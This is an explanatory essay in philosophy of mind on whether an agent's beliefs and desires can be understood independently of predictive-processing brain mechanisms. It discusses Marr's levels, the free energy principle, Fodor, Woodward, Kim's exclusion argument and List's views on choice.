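# Can a mind's high-level agency be understood independently of its predictive low-level mechanisms?

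## What is being asked, and what counts as the low level?

Predictive processing is a family of theories in neuroscience and philosophy which hold that the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and works to reduce the errors in those predictions. People ordinarily explain one another's behavior by citing beliefs, desires, plans and choices. They treat each other as agents, meaning that their beliefs and goals explain what they do, and that they would act differently if those beliefs or goals changed. Both kinds of explanation apply to the same creature, and often to the same arm movement. Philosophers and cognitive scientists disagree about how much explanations by beliefs and goals depend on the predictive machinery, and about whether anyone could study, test and trust such explanations without knowing anything about that machinery.

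A thirsty person reaches for a cup of water. A physiologist can describe how cells in the cortex fire, electrical signals travel down the spinal cord, and muscles in the shoulder and forearm contract. A predictive processing theorist can say that the brain predicts the sensations of a hand closing round a cup, the actual sensations don't match, and the arm moves to remove the error. A friend would say that the person wanted a drink and believed the cup held water. These descriptions are compatible, and all three may be true of the same reach.

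### Levels of description

A level of description is a choice of which variables to use in describing a system, such as voltages, program steps, or beliefs and goals. The vision researcher David Marr's scheme of levels, which is especially influential in cognitive science, grew out of disappointment with the study of single neurons. Marr (1982), in *The Philosophy and the Approach*, recalls how promising that work had looked in the 1950s and 1960s. Horace Barlow had found cells in the frog's retina that respond best to a small dark disc moving to and fro, and an intact frog that sees such a disc turns towards it, jumps and snaps. Barlow took the cells for "bug detectors" and later proposed that describing what individual nerve cells signal to one another would be enough for a functional understanding of the whole nervous system.

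Marr shared the excitement at first but later lost it. His own theory of the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain, treated it as a memory for motor skills in which each of 15 million cells could learn more than 200 patterns. He complained that even if the theory was right, no one could learn from it how to program a mechanical arm. He also thought it would not help much to find a cell that fired only at the sight of one's grandmother, because the finding would not explain why a brain should have such a cell or how it could construct one out of simpler cells.

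Marr's remedy was to ask separately what a system computes and why, what algorithm it uses, and what hardware runs that algorithm. Cognitive scientists call these the computational, algorithmic and implementational levels. *How general are Marr's levels of analysis?* (Jurjako, 2025) illustrates them with how we recognise objects by sight. At the computational level, an investigator states the task: mapping a flat image on the retina to a labelled solid object, such as a cat or a dog. At the algorithmic level, the investigator looks for representations and steps that would carry out the mapping. A candidate algorithm might find sudden changes in light intensity, treat them as edges, work out shape and texture from the edges, and compare the result with memory. At the implementational level, the investigator looks for the tissue that runs the algorithm, from the retina to the primary visual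 cortex and the inferotemporal cortex.

In an earlier working paper, *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology*, Marr (1976) distinguished four levels and called them "nearly independent". On Marr's account, they are only nearly independent because the choice of algorithm depends on both the problem, which fixes what a system has to compute, and the available hardware, which fixes which mechanisms it can use. Knowing the task therefore gives someone some grounds for guessing the algorithm, and also knowing the hardware gives them more.

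Supervenience is a relation between levels in which nothing can differ at the higher level without some difference at the lower level. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience* entry gives the example of a forger who copies an El Greco painting down to the last molecule of pigment. The copy and the original must share every property that supervenes on their molecules. Being a genuine El Greco does not supervene on the molecules of the canvas alone, because El Greco painted only one of the two. Something similar may hold for thoughts. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience and Mind*, if a person's physical duplicate lived among people who used the word "arthritis" more loosely, the duplicate's thoughts would seem to have a different content. If so, what a person believes supervenes on the brain together with its surroundings, and a complete description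 of the brain would leave out part of the belief.

Supervenience by itself settles very little. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes it as a pattern in how properties vary together, and reports an old worry that such a pattern may only be a sign that one thing determines another, not the determination itself. Someone can accept that no two people could differ in their desires without some physical difference, in them or around them, and still hold either that the physical facts explain the desires or that they explain nothing of interest about them.

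Multiple realisability is the possibility that many different lower-level arrangements produce the same higher-level state or function. In Jurjako's example, a person can transfer money with a hand gesture, a spoken command or some other movement, and these have nothing in common except that they transfer the money. Sprevak (2021), in *Predictive coding IV*, cites work on at least five dissimilar biophysical processes in the brain that could each carry out multiplication. Some philosophers have argued from such cases that psychology can ignore physical detail, but that conclusion does not follow from the definition alone.

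### How predictive processing works

The theory starts from a problem in perception. The brain receives only the effects of things on the senses, and many different causes could produce the same effect. A cup, a bowl further away and a good photograph of either could all produce the same pattern on the retina. Wiese and Metzinger (2017) describe the predictive solution in *Vanilla PP for Philosophers*, a primer for readers without mathematics. Inferring a cause from its effect is hard, but predicting the effects of a supposed cause is easier. So the brain guesses the cause, predicts the resulting sensory signal, compares the prediction with the actual signal, and uses the mismatch to improve the guess.

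The idea goes back to the nineteenth century, when the physicist and physiologist Hermann von Helmholtz noticed that the world seems to stay still when people move their eyes but to jump when they press on an eyeball with a finger. He inferred that the brain predicts and cancels the visual effects of its own commands to the eye muscles, but makes no such prediction when a finger moves the eye.

Modern versions arrange the guesses in a hierarchy. In *Predictive Coding*, Millidge, Seth and Buckley (2021) describe each layer as sending down predictions of the activity in the layer immediately below it. The prediction error, which is the part of that activity the prediction missed, travels up, and the higher layer uses it to revise its own activity. Low layers represent fine, local detail, such as a patch of contrast, and high layers represent things that stay the same while the detail changes,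 such as the presence of a cup. Prediction errors drive both perception, in which neurons change their firing rates to reduce the errors quickly, and learning, in which the connections between neurons change strength to reduce them slowly.

A simulation that Rajesh Rao and Dana Ballard published in 1999 made the scheme respectable among neuroscientists. Some cells in the visual cortex fire when a bar ends just outside the small region they respond to, but not when it extends well beyond that region. The older view, in which each cell detects a feature in its own region and passes the result upwards, cannot explain this, because the cell receives no input from outside its region. In Rao and Ballard's network, the higher layer predicted that a bar would continue. A long bar matched the prediction and produced no error, while a short one violated it and made the simulated cell fire. This shows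 that a predictive network would behave as these cells do, but other kinds of network with feedback might as well, so the match alone does not establish that the cortex is a predictive network.

Some errors should count more than others. A glimpse in fog should change a prediction less than a clear view would, and a confident prediction should change less than a hunch. Precision is the weight that the brain gives to a prediction or a signal. Formally, it is the inverse of variance, which measures how widely a quantity scatters. Friston and Parr (2026), in *The phantastic organ*, compare its role with that of the Kalman gain, which engineers use to decide how far a new measurement should shift a running estimate. How far a signal should shift a prediction depends on how precise the signal is relative to the prediction.

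A worked case shows the rule. Suppose the brain of the thirsty person predicts that the hand is 10 cm forward of its resting place, with a precision of 4. The signal from the muscles and joints puts the hand at 0 cm, with a precision of 1. If both uncertainties follow the bell-shaped Gaussian curve, the best estimate is the average of the two values, weighted by precision:

estimate = (4 × 10 + 1 × 0) / (4 + 1) = 8 cm

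The same estimate can be calculated from the prediction error. The signal is 10 cm below the prediction and has one fifth of the total precision, so the estimate moves by a fifth of the error, from 10 cm to 8 cm. With the precisions swapped, the signal has four fifths of the total and the estimate drops to 2 cm.

| Precision of the prediction (10 cm) | Precision of the signal (0 cm) | Share of the error that counts | Estimate |
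|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 1/5 | 8 cm |
| 1 | 4 | 4/5 | 2 cm |
| 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 5 cm |
| 40 | 10 | 1/5 | 8 cm |

Multiplying both precisions by ten, as in the last row, doesn't change the estimate, because it depends only on their ratio. Their absolute values do affect how certain the estimate is. In the first row, the estimate has a precision of 5, higher than either input's, as one would expect from combining two sources of evidence.

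The brain can remove a prediction error by revising the prediction to fit the signal, or by moving the body so that the signal comes to fit the prediction. In active inference, which extends predictive processing to action, behaviour makes predictions or preferences come true. For example, if the brain predicts that the hand is 10 cm forward and the arm then moves there, the signal matches the prediction and the error disappears. Karl Friston, the neuroscientist most closely associated with these theories, and his colleagues also use "active inference" more widely, for both perception and action.

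Precision determines whether the brain gives up its prediction or moves the arm to fulfil it. Wiese and Metzinger describe a person about to scratch her chin. Her brain adopts the hypothesis that she is already scratching it, which implies sensations in the arm that she does not have. If her brain gave full weight to their absence, it would drop the hypothesis and her arm would stay still. To move, it has to turn down the precision of the signals reporting that the arm is still. In the reaching case, this corresponds to the first row of the table, where the prediction survives nearly intact and leaves a large gap for the muscles to close. In the second row, the brain has mostly given up the prediction before the arm can move to fulfil it. A testable consequence is that close attention to a limb's sensations, which on this theory raises their precision, should interfere with moving the limb.

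Friston and Parr describe a simulation in which predictions of this kind move an arm. The simulated agent expects a series of points in space to attract its finger, one after another. From that expectation it predicts how its joints should feel, and simple reflexes apply forces to the joints until the predictions hold. The arm traces loops that look like handwritten letters, and the model never issues a separate motor command. Some of the model's internal units also become active when the agent only watches the same movements. Like Rao and Ballard's network, the simulation shows that the mechanism is sufficient to produce a certain behaviour, but it does not show that human arms work this way.

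Thirst begins with signals from the body. Wiese and Metzinger borrow a similar example, blood sugar, from the neuroscientist Anil Seth. A fall in blood sugar leads to a craving for sweet things and to prediction errors higher in the hierarchy, where the brain predicts what the body should feel like and what should be going on around it. The body can resolve these errors by breaking down its fat stores or by finding and eating something sweet. Similarly, the thirsty person's brain predicts a body with enough water in it, and reaching for the cup helps make that prediction true. Whether such a prediction is a desire, or replaces one, is disputed.

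### Predictive processing and the free energy principle

Sprevak (2024), in *Predictive coding I*, lists "predictive coding", "predictive processing" and "free energy minimisation" among the labels used for what looks like one view. Distinguishing them helps with the question about agency, because the claims behind the labels differ greatly in how much they imply about brains.

The free energy principle is the most general. It is a mathematical claim that any system that persists can be described as if it minimised a bound on surprise. Surprise here means the negative natural logarithm of a state's probability. A fish that spends 999 of every 1,000 moments in water has a surprise of about 0.001 when in water and about 6.9 when out of it. Living things stay alive by keeping to the small range of states in which their kind can survive, which in these terms means keeping surprise low.

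An organism cannot calculate its own surprise directly, since it would have to add up every possible cause of what it senses. It can calculate a quantity that is never smaller than the surprise. Jurjako gives it in this form, where s stands for the sensory signals, h for a hypothesis about their causes, and Q(h) for the organism's working estimate:

free energy = D[Q(h) ‖ P(h | s)] − log P(s)

The first part, D, measures how far the organism's estimate is from the one exact probabilistic reasoning would give, and it is never negative. The second part, −log P(s), is the surprise. Suppose D is 0.5 and the surprise is 2, so the free energy is 2.5. Better perception can lower it only to 2. To get below 2, the organism must act to change what it senses. Perception and action, the two ways of removing an error, are therefore also the two ways of lowering free energy.

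The equation has no terms for neurons, layers or errors passing up a hierarchy, which come in only with further assumptions. If the uncertainties are Gaussian, then minimising free energy amounts to minimising precision-weighted prediction errors, and the general principle yields predictive coding. A later step is to propose which cells carry the errors and which carry the predictions. Friston and Parr present the theories in roughly this order. They also explain that the philosopher Andy Clark chose the name "predictive processing" in 2013 because he wanted a term broader than "predictive coding", which many people took to exclude action, but without the heavier commitments of the free energy principle.

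Friston and Parr accept that the free energy principle covers any system with characteristic states, from a process in a single synapse to a person, so for them the question is how a given brain obeys it, not whether it does. That is a fair position for a mathematical principle, but a description that fits a synapse as well as a person cannot by itself explain what is special about a person. Finding that people minimise free energy also would not show which mechanism they use.

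### Which level is the low one?

Defenders of predictive processing make claims at all three of Marr's levels, so the theory can't simply be treated as a single level below beliefs and desires. Sprevak sets out these claims, and Millidge and colleagues count this range in the theory's favour. At the computational level, defenders say that the brain's task is to minimise prediction error over its sensory input. At the algorithmic level, they describe layers, predictions, errors and weights. At the implementational level, they name parts of the cortex. Wiese and Metzinger call the theory "computational, not neurophysiological", which seems to conflict with this, but they use "computational" in its ordinary sense of information processing, which covers both Marr's computational and algorithmic levels.

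Summaries of the theory understate the gap between the algorithm and its implementation in the brain. Sprevak gives an example in which Rao and Ballard and Michael Spratling group the units of the same algorithm into layers differently. If each layer corresponds to an area of the cortex, Rao and Ballard's grouping implies that errors travel from lower areas to higher ones and predictions travel back, while Spratling's implies the opposite. A recording that showed errors travelling upwards would therefore support the predictive algorithm only if one already accepted a view about how it maps onto the brain.

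Sprevak sees a dilemma for the theory's defenders. Unless they say how the brain implements the algorithm, nobody can test the algorithm against neural data. But if they propose a mapping between the two, the test depends on that mapping, which may be wrong. Most of them adopt a broad, provisional mapping that they can change later, at the risk that no result will ever count against the algorithm.

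The predictive mechanism, too, is multiply realisable. Sprevak's candidates for the physical processes that set precision in the brain include the release of neuromodulators, chemicals that alter how strongly neurons respond, and fast synchronised rhythms in groups of cells, which have little in common apart from that role. Friston and Parr similarly raise the possibility that distinct cells carry prediction errors, or that the errors exist only as currents within the cells whose firing carries the predictions. "Prediction error" is itself a high-level description relative to cells and currents, because it specifies a role but little about what fills it.

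"Low" is a relative term. A prediction error is low-level compared with wanting a drink, but high-level compared with a current across a membrane. When people ask whether agency is independent of the predictive mechanism, they usually mean the algorithm of predictions, errors and precisions, together with whatever tissue runs it. If a surgeon could replace the tissue with something else that ran the same algorithm with the same settings, the person would presumably still reach for a drink. This does not show that the reach, or the desire behind it, would stay the same under a different algorithm. Independence from neurons is therefore a weaker claim than independence from prediction, and an argument for one can easily be mistaken for an argument for the other.

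### Do Marr's levels apply to whole persons?

Marr designed his levels for vision, and philosophers dispute whether they also apply to a person who wants a drink. Many distinguish personal explanations, which concern the whole individual, from subpersonal ones, which concern parts and processes within the individual. The philosopher José Bermúdez, whose work Jurjako examines, identifies personal explanations by three features. They use words such as "belief", "desire" and "intention". They group together actions that have no physical feature in common, like the various ways of transferring money. They also depend on the assumption that people are at least minimally rational, so that a belief and a desire make an action sensible as well as likely. Bermúdez calls the question of how personal explanations relate to explanations in terms of neurons and mechanisms the interface problem.

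In a 2005 book, Bermúdez argued that Marr's scheme, with the person at the top, the algorithm in the middle and the brain at the bottom, is not a ready-made solution. The scheme suits modules, a term he takes from Jerry Fodor for systems that handle one well-defined kind of problem and draw on a limited range of information, as early vision does, but ordinary thinking draws on anything the person knows. Even if the scheme could handle some kinds of thinking, he doubted that it could handle the mind as a whole, because nobody can state what the mind as a whole is for precisely enough to yield an algorithm.

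Jurjako replies to the point about modules with an everyday example. Someone sees sunshine, hears rain, and concludes that it is sunny and raining. The conclusion combines information from different senses, so the ability to draw it is not modular as Bermúdez uses the term. We can still say what this ability does (it takes in representations and produces new ones that follow from them), propose rules by which it might do so, and look for the brain areas involved. This seems right, and it means Marr's method is not limited to vision and similar abilities.

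Jurjako's reply about the mind as a whole relies on active inference. He suggests that the mind's task is to minimise free energy. Its algorithms are the models that researchers build for particular abilities, such as choosing between options, and its implementation is the cells and chemicals that researchers link to parts of those models. Jurjako offers this as a proof of concept and allows that active inference may be an inadequate theory of the mind.

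The reply succeeds only in part. Bermúdez asked for a task definite enough to yield an algorithm, and "minimise free energy" yields one only after a researcher has decided which system to model, what it can sense, what it can do and which outcomes it prefers. The researcher is then modelling a particular ability in a particular setting, much like in the sun and rain example. Placing beliefs and desires at Marr's computational level, as Jurjako's account does, raises a further difficulty. That level concerns what a system has to accomplish, whereas the thirsty person's desire is a state that began after a salty lunch, will end after a drink and helps cause the reach. A list of the tasks that minds perform does not obviously contain any such states.

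Jurjako warns that "belief" in active inference models means a probability distribution, normally one that describes some subpersonal part of the brain. The estimate that the hand is 8 cm forward is a belief in this sense, but the thirsty person probably has no opinion about the hand's exact position. Arguing from "the brain is made of beliefs" to "the theory explains what people believe" therefore changes the meaning of the word.

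### Three kinds of independence

The claim that agency can be understood independently of its mechanism can mean any of three things, and evidence for one does not necessarily support the others.

The most modest claim is that investigators can study agency without studying the mechanism. To find out why a person reached for a cup, they can ask the person, or check whether the person still reaches after drinking a pint of water or seeing someone empty the cup. Psychologists working at the personal level do the same more carefully, using reaction times and verbal reports. This methodological independence requires only that such work be possible and produce reliable results, so studying the mechanism could still add a great deal.

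A stronger claim, which might be called informational independence, is that once an observer knows what a person believes and wants, facts about predictions, errors and precisions neither improve the forecast of what the person will do nor offer any further way of changing it. This can be tested, at least in principle, and it probably has exceptions. Friston and Parr discuss people with Parkinson's disease, who move slowly and little, and attribute the slowness to low precision in the planning of movement. Medication that acts on dopamine improves these patients' movement before they have had time to learn anything. A patient may want a cup just as much before the dose as after it, and in that case someone who knows about the dose can predict the reach better than someone who knows only about the desire. The exception matters more for some predictions than for others, since the dose may have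 a large effect on how fast the hand moves but a small one on whether the patient gets a drink.

Finally, conceptual independence is the claim that no discovery about the mechanism could show that people lack beliefs and desires, or force anyone to revise what those words mean. Wiese and Metzinger treat it as an open question how far scientists who adopt predictive processing will need to revise everyday psychological concepts. For example, if a prediction is enough to move the arm, a theorist may ask what the desire to move it adds to the explanation.

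Informational independence can fail while the other two survive, as the Parkinson's case suggests. A doctor who uses the dose to predict how quickly a patient will move has no reason to stop saying that the patient wants a drink, and a psychologist can still study what patients want without measuring dopamine. Conceptual independence can also fail by itself. Investigators might predict what people do as accurately by attributing beliefs and desires to them as by using any brain scan, and still find that the states behind the behaviour do not divide into two kinds, one for how things are and one for how the person would like them to be.

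## Why might low-level detail be irrelevant to agency?

Philosophers who think that psychology does not need neuroscience often argue from the variety of things that could have a mind. In 1967 Hilary Putnam argued that if pain were a particular physical state of the brain, every creature that can feel pain, octopuses as well as mammals, would have to be capable of that state. He thought it very unlikely that one physical description would fit them all. Jerry Fodor extended the argument from pain to whole sciences.

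### Kinds that cut across physics

Fodor (1974), in *Special Sciences*, argued against reductivism, the view that every law of psychology, economics and the other "special" sciences must eventually reduce to a law of physics. Suppose psychologists discover that any state of kind S₁ brings about a state of kind S₂. To reduce this law, physicists would need a physical law to match it, together with bridge laws that pair each psychological kind with a single physical kind:

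- S₁ → S₂ (the law of psychology)
- S₁ ↔ P₁ and S₂ ↔ P₂ (the bridge laws)
- P₁ → P₂ (the law of physics)

Fodor doubted that the bridge laws exist, using money as his example. Gresham's law holds, roughly, that bad money drives out good. People pay with strings of wampum, with dollar bills or by signing a cheque, so a physical description that covered every payment would be "wildly disjunctive", a long list of unrelated items joined by "or". To count as a law, a bridge law would also have to cover every system of money that people could invent. No law of physics contains such a list, and Fodor thought that if all payments matched a single physical kind, it would be an accident on a cosmic scale.

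Fodor expected the same of psychology. A nervous system may achieve the same psychological end through many different neurological processes, and machines without neurons might also fit psychological descriptions. Following Putnam, Fodor added that if there are any such machines, there are probably vast numbers of them, since engineers could build equivalent ones out of practically anything. He accepted that each payment and each thought is a physical event, and denied only that physics groups these events in the same way as economics or psychology.

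Fodor offered this as an empirical bet, and some philosophers and biologists have since questioned how often brains produce the same state in different ways. Even if he was right, his argument only gives psychologists a reason not to expect a translation of "wants a drink" into neuroscience. The different physical forms of wanting a drink may still have different effects. Cash and cheques are both money, for example, but a cheque can bounce, so an economist who knows only that a customer has paid may be wrong about whether the shop will end up with the money. Fodor himself said that the laws of the special sciences typically have exceptions, and physical detail may explain those exceptions.

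### Is a neural network mere implementation?

In 1988 Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn made a related argument against connectionism, the programme of explaining thought with networks of simple units joined by connections of varying strength. Anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. Fodor and Pylyshyn called this systematicity, and explained it by supposing that thoughts have parts, as sentences do, and that mental processes respond to how the parts are arranged. They argued that a network without such structured representations leaves systematicity unexplained, while a network with them is running a system of symbols and rules, which is then the psychological theory. The network would be "mere implementation", about as relevant to psychology as a computer's transistors are to someone writing a program for it.

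Paul Smolensky, who defended connectionism in the same year, compared the rules to Newtonian mechanics and the network to quantum mechanics. Newton's laws are very accurate approximations for large, slow objects, but physicists need the deeper theory to say where they fail. Smolensky gave the example of a network that answered questions about a simple electrical circuit. Given a well-posed question and unlimited time, it answered as if it were applying Ohm's law, although no part of it contained the law. When it had inconsistent information or too little time, its answers could be predicted from the activity of its units but not from the law.

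Fodor and Pylyshyn could accept that example and reply that it concerns performance under pressure, and that the rules still describe what the system is able to do. But predicting what a hurried or confused person will do next requires an account of performance. Whether a network is "mere" implementation therefore depends on how closely the symbolic description fits and which behaviour we want to predict. Even if the rules matched a person's conclusions perfectly, we could not tell from them how long the person takes to reach those conclusions, or which abilities a stroke would destroy.

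### Conditional irrelevance

Woodward (2018), in *Explanatory Autonomy*, put the idea that detail doesn't matter into a form that people can test. He belongs to the interventionist school, which says that one variable causes another if some intervention on the first would change the second. Let H be a higher-level variable such as what a person wants, L the lower-level detail, and E the outcome to be explained. L is conditionally irrelevant to E, given H, when three things hold:

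1. Some interventions on H change E.
2. Some interventions on L change E.
3. With H fixed at any value, changes in L that keep H at that value do not change E.

Because of the second condition, the definition allows neurons to affect what people do. A surgeon who altered enough of them could abolish a desire, for example. The definition requires only that neurons affect E through the desire, so that changing the neurons without changing the desire would not change E.

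A gas comes close to this ideal. Its pressure, volume and temperature depend on its molecules, and making the molecules move faster heats the gas. But if someone rearranged the molecules and kept those three quantities the same, the gas would behave as before for all but a vanishingly small set of arrangements. Woodward therefore allows the third condition to hold only for almost all values of L, or for the values likely to occur in ordinary circumstances. He quotes the physicists Nigel Goldenfeld and Leo Kadanoff, who remark that without this insensitivity, modeling a bulldozer would require modeling its quarks.

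Woodward claims only that, when the conditions hold, the higher-level explanation is no worse than the lower-level one. The higher-level explanation usually also has the advantage that someone can actually produce it. Richard Feynman had helped to create the theory that governs the electrons in superconductors, but in the mid-1950s he said that he did not understand superconductivity. The theory presumably implied an explanation, but nobody had it until John Bardeen, Leon Cooper and Robert Schrieffer worked out which features of the electrons mattered.

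Franklin-Hall (2016), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's Variables Problem*, objected that high-level explanations are always worse by interventionists' own standards, because they mention fewer of the features on which an outcome depends and so answer fewer questions about what would have happened if things had been different. Woodward replies that once the temperature of a gas is fixed, its behaviour mostly does not depend on the additional low-level features. That is a good answer for gases, but he is much less confident about minds. He thinks it plausible that facts about the nervous system remain relevant to many psychological phenomena even given all the psychological facts. In such cases he prefers an explanation that mixes the two levels to a purely psychological one.

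*Autonomy generalised* builds on Woodward's definition to describe partial autonomy, in which fixing the higher-level facts makes some lower-level details irrelevant but not others. For example, when a thirsty person reaches for a drink, dopamine may still matter, as it does in Parkinson's disease, while the exact order in which thousands of cortical cells fire does not.

### Neither too specific nor too general

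Conditional irrelevance lets an investigator ignore detail, but it does not determine which higher-level variable to use instead. Philosophers discuss that choice as a question of proportionality, using an example from a 1992 paper by Stephen Yablo. A pigeon called Sophie, who has learned to peck only at red targets, sees a scarlet one and pecks. The Brains Blog's *Proportionality* (2021) explains that Yablo preferred to cite red as the cause because citing scarlet would leave out the fact that she would have pecked at any other shade of red.

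In *Non-Reductive Physicalism and the Limits of the Exclusion Principle*, List and Menzies turn the preference into two tests. In relevantly similar situations, the effect must occur whenever the cause is present, and never when it is absent.

| Proposed cause | Does Sophie peck whenever it is present? | Does she hold back whenever it is absent? |
|---|---|---|
| The target is scarlet | Yes | No, she also pecks at crimson |
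| The target is red | Yes | Yes |
| The target has some colour | No, she ignores blue | Yes |

Their other example is a drug that cures patients at any regular dose of 150 mg or more. A patient takes 150 mg and recovers. A dose of at least 150 mg made the difference. "More than 50 mg" is too general a cause, because 100 mg would have failed, and "exactly 150 mg" is too specific, because 200 mg would have worked.

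Franklin-Hall objects that rules of this kind can pick out the wrong level. If an investigator considers only two colours, scarlet and cyan, "scarlet" passes both tests. Requiring the investigator to consider every possibility leads to the opposite mistake. Suppose Sophie also pecks when someone tickles her chin or stimulates her cerebellum with a current. The best cause would then seem to be "a red target or a tickle or a current", which covers every case but barely explains why she pecked this time.

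Woodward answers by comparing how much of the pattern of dependence each choice of variables captures. A variable with only the values scarlet and cyan doesn't cover maroon or green. A variable that lumps colour and tickling together leaves out the fact that an experimenter can tickle the bird without changing the target, and that a blindfold would block the effect of the colour but not that of the tickle. A psychologist who used "wants a drink" for whatever precedes reaching for a cup would be lumping causes together in the same way. The desire is a better explanation if it also accounts for other behaviour, such as a walk to the tap.

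### Kim's exclusion argument

Jaegwon Kim argued that none of this gives the mind any causal work to do. His target was non-reductive physicalism, which holds that mental properties differ from physical properties, supervene on them, and still cause things to happen. The version of the argument that List and Menzies sketch runs as follows:

1. Suppose that a mental property M, such as the intention to pick up a cup, causes a piece of behaviour B.
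2. M supervenes on a physical property P of the brain and is distinct from it.
3. The physical world is causally closed, so B has a sufficient physical cause.
4. That cause is plausibly P.
5. If P is causally sufficient for B, then no distinct property that supervenes on P can cause B.
6. So M does not cause B, which contradicts step 1.

Step 5 is the exclusion principle. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and the Causal Exclusion Problem* states it more broadly, as the claim that no event has more than one sufficient cause, and calls the exclusion problem the leading objection to non-reductive physicalism. Philosophers usually make an exception for coincidences, such as two marksmen who hit the same victim at once, but nobody thinks an intention and its neural basis coincide by luck every time a person acts.

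Kim's principle cannot be a reason to prefer prediction errors to desires as causes, though a defender of predictive processing might welcome it as one. If it deprives desires of causal power because they supervene on brains, it also deprives prediction errors of causal power, because they supervene on currents and chemicals. Potter and Mitchell (2022), in *Naturalising Agent Causation*, point out that once someone accepts the step from psychological states to neural ones, nothing obvious prevents further steps to ions and eventually to quantum fields.

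### Testing the reply from List and Menzies

List and Menzies reject step 5 by applying their two tests to an experiment on monkeys. Richard Andersen and his colleagues at Caltech recorded from individual neurons in the parietal reach region, where the brain encodes plans to reach for particular targets. A computer program used the neurons' firing to predict which of eight targets a monkey would reach for, and was right 67.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing. The program used average firing rates, and many different sequences of firing produce the same average, so different sequences can encode the same intention.

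Suppose a monkey intends to reach for a piece of fruit, its neurons fire in a particular sequence, and it reaches. It would not have reached without the intention, but if that exact sequence had not occurred, a similar one would probably have carried the same intention, and the monkey would still have reached. The sequence therefore fails the test of absence, as scarlet did, even though it was sufficient for the reach. List and Menzies conclude that the intention, not the sequence, caused the reach.

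They don't claim that this holds everywhere. The answer depends on what would have happened if the same intention had taken a different neural form:

| The same intention in a different neural form | What made the difference to the reach |
|---|---|
| The reach would still have followed in the most similar cases | The intention only |
| Such cases lie outside normal variation, and no reach would have followed in the nearest of them | Both the intention and the neural state |
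| Such cases lie within normal variation, and no reach would have followed | The neural state only |

List and Menzies call the first pattern realisation-insensitive. They prove that in such cases the exclusion principle works in reverse, with the higher-level cause excluding the lower-level one. They conclude that the principle is true of some systems and false of others, so philosophers have to assess it for each system.

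Andersen's recordings do not show which row monkeys belong in. The program's success shows that average firing rates carry information about the target, but not that the exact firing sequence is irrelevant. To show that, an experimenter would have to change the sequence, keep the intention the same, and see whether the reach changed. List and Menzies instead assume that the most similar cases without the sequence are ones in which another sequence carries the same intention. They defend this as the way people ordinarily judge causes and as a common requirement in the special sciences. The assumption is a sensible default, but a sceptic about the independence of agency would want it tested.

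The conclusion that the neural state did not cause the reach also seems too strong. *Causal Exclusion and the Limits of Proportionality* argues that replies of this kind are flawed because they require causes to be proportional to their effects, and that nobody should rely on this requirement to defend mental causation. Woodward avoids the problem by treating proportionality as a guide to which explanations are better. On his view, saying that the scarlet colour caused the peck is true but less informative than saying that the red colour did. Similarly, the monkey's intention and the firing sequence would both be causes of the reach, but the intention would be more useful to know about. This is enough to answer Kim, whose argument requires the neural cause to exclude the mental one.

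Kim could reply that causation is production, in which a cause generates its effect. He thought this required more than that the effect would not have occurred without the cause. List and Menzies answer that he never explained what production is. If it means only that the effect reliably follows the cause, then a man who takes contraceptive pills thereby causes himself not to become pregnant. The example shows that an outcome can reliably follow something that did not cause it, though someone might still give a better account of production, perhaps as a transfer of energy. The question about agency can be answered without such an account, because it is whether knowing what a person wants helps others predict and change what the person does. List and Menzies are right to treat this as a question about difference-making.

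Even if List and Menzies are completely right, philosophers who believe that whole agents cause things would still object that the explanation leaves out the agent. Potter and Mitchell distinguish replacing a description of the whole system with a finer one, as Kim does, from attributing the behaviour to one part of the system. Saying that the intention caused the monkey's reach avoids the first but still attributes the reach to a state inside the monkey. The objection matters less if agency means acting in ways that beliefs and goals explain, because we would then expect the cause to be a state such as an intention.

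### Choice in a deterministic world

Christian List has also argued that people can have a real choice between alternatives even if physics is deterministic, meaning that the state of the universe at one time fixes everything that follows. His argument relies on a precise account of levels. In *Levels of Description and Levels of Reality* (List 2022), a level can be a way of sorting possible states of the world into groups, known as coarse-graining. People who describe the world at that level can tell the groups apart but not the states within a group. One level is higher than another if its groups result from merging the other's groups. Biology and geology may each be higher than physics without either being higher than the other. Beliefs and predictions could be related in this way if some beliefs can differ while the brain's predictions stay the same, and vice versa.

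List (2023) argues in *Agential possibilities* that we cannot explain human behaviour without treating people as agents, an approach the philosopher Daniel Dennett calls the intentional stance. List also argues that such explanations presuppose that people have alternatives to choose from, and that these alternatives are compatible with physical determinism because what is possible for an agent differs from what is physically possible.

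To support the first claim, List describes asking one taxi driver to go to Victoria Station and another, the next day, to go to King's Cross. Both drivers reach the right station. A physical account of their brains and cars would be immensely complicated and would probably miss what the rides had in common, namely that each driver understood the request and had a reason to carry it out. The example strongly supports talking about beliefs and intentions, but it gives weaker support for open alternatives, since someone could explain both rides by what the drivers wanted without deciding whether they could have done anything else.

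The claim about determinism is the most surprising, and Gebharter (2020), in *Free will as a higher-level phenomenon?*, built a small model to test it. The model has three physical states, numbered 0, 1 and 2, and three moments. Each physical state leads with certainty to the state with the same number at the next moment. The agent's own states are coarser, so that one of them can take either of two physical forms. Gebharter leaves the agent's states abstract, but List's example of choosing between tea and coffee fits them well:

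| Physical state | Probability | Agent at the first two moments | Agent at the third moment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | Set on tea | Takes tea |
| 1 | 0.3 | Undecided | Takes tea |
| 2 | 0.5 | Undecided | Takes coffee |

An undecided agent is in physical state 1 or 2, which together have a probability of 0.8. The chance that an undecided agent takes tea is therefore 0.3/0.8, or 0.375, and the chance of coffee is 0.5/0.8, or 0.625. So far the model supports List, because each physical state leads to only one outcome, but at the agent's level "undecided" can lead to either drink.

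Gebharter then objects to the probabilities in the second column. In a deterministic world the actual physical state is 0, 1 or 2, and whichever it is has a probability of 1, which leaves only one possible course of action. If the state is 1, the agent is undecided and then takes tea, with no chance of coffee. Gebharter concludes that the spread of probabilities could only represent ignorance of the physical state. That might explain why people feel free, but it wouldn't show that they are free, as List set out to do.

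Gebharter and List agree on the arithmetic but disagree about what to hold fixed when asking what is possible for an agent. Gebharter holds fixed the actual physical state and the laws of nature. List holds fixed only what the agent's level describes, which here is the fact that the agent is undecided, and treats the physical state as part of a different question. Further calculation could not show which of them is right, because each calculation already assumes one of these premises.

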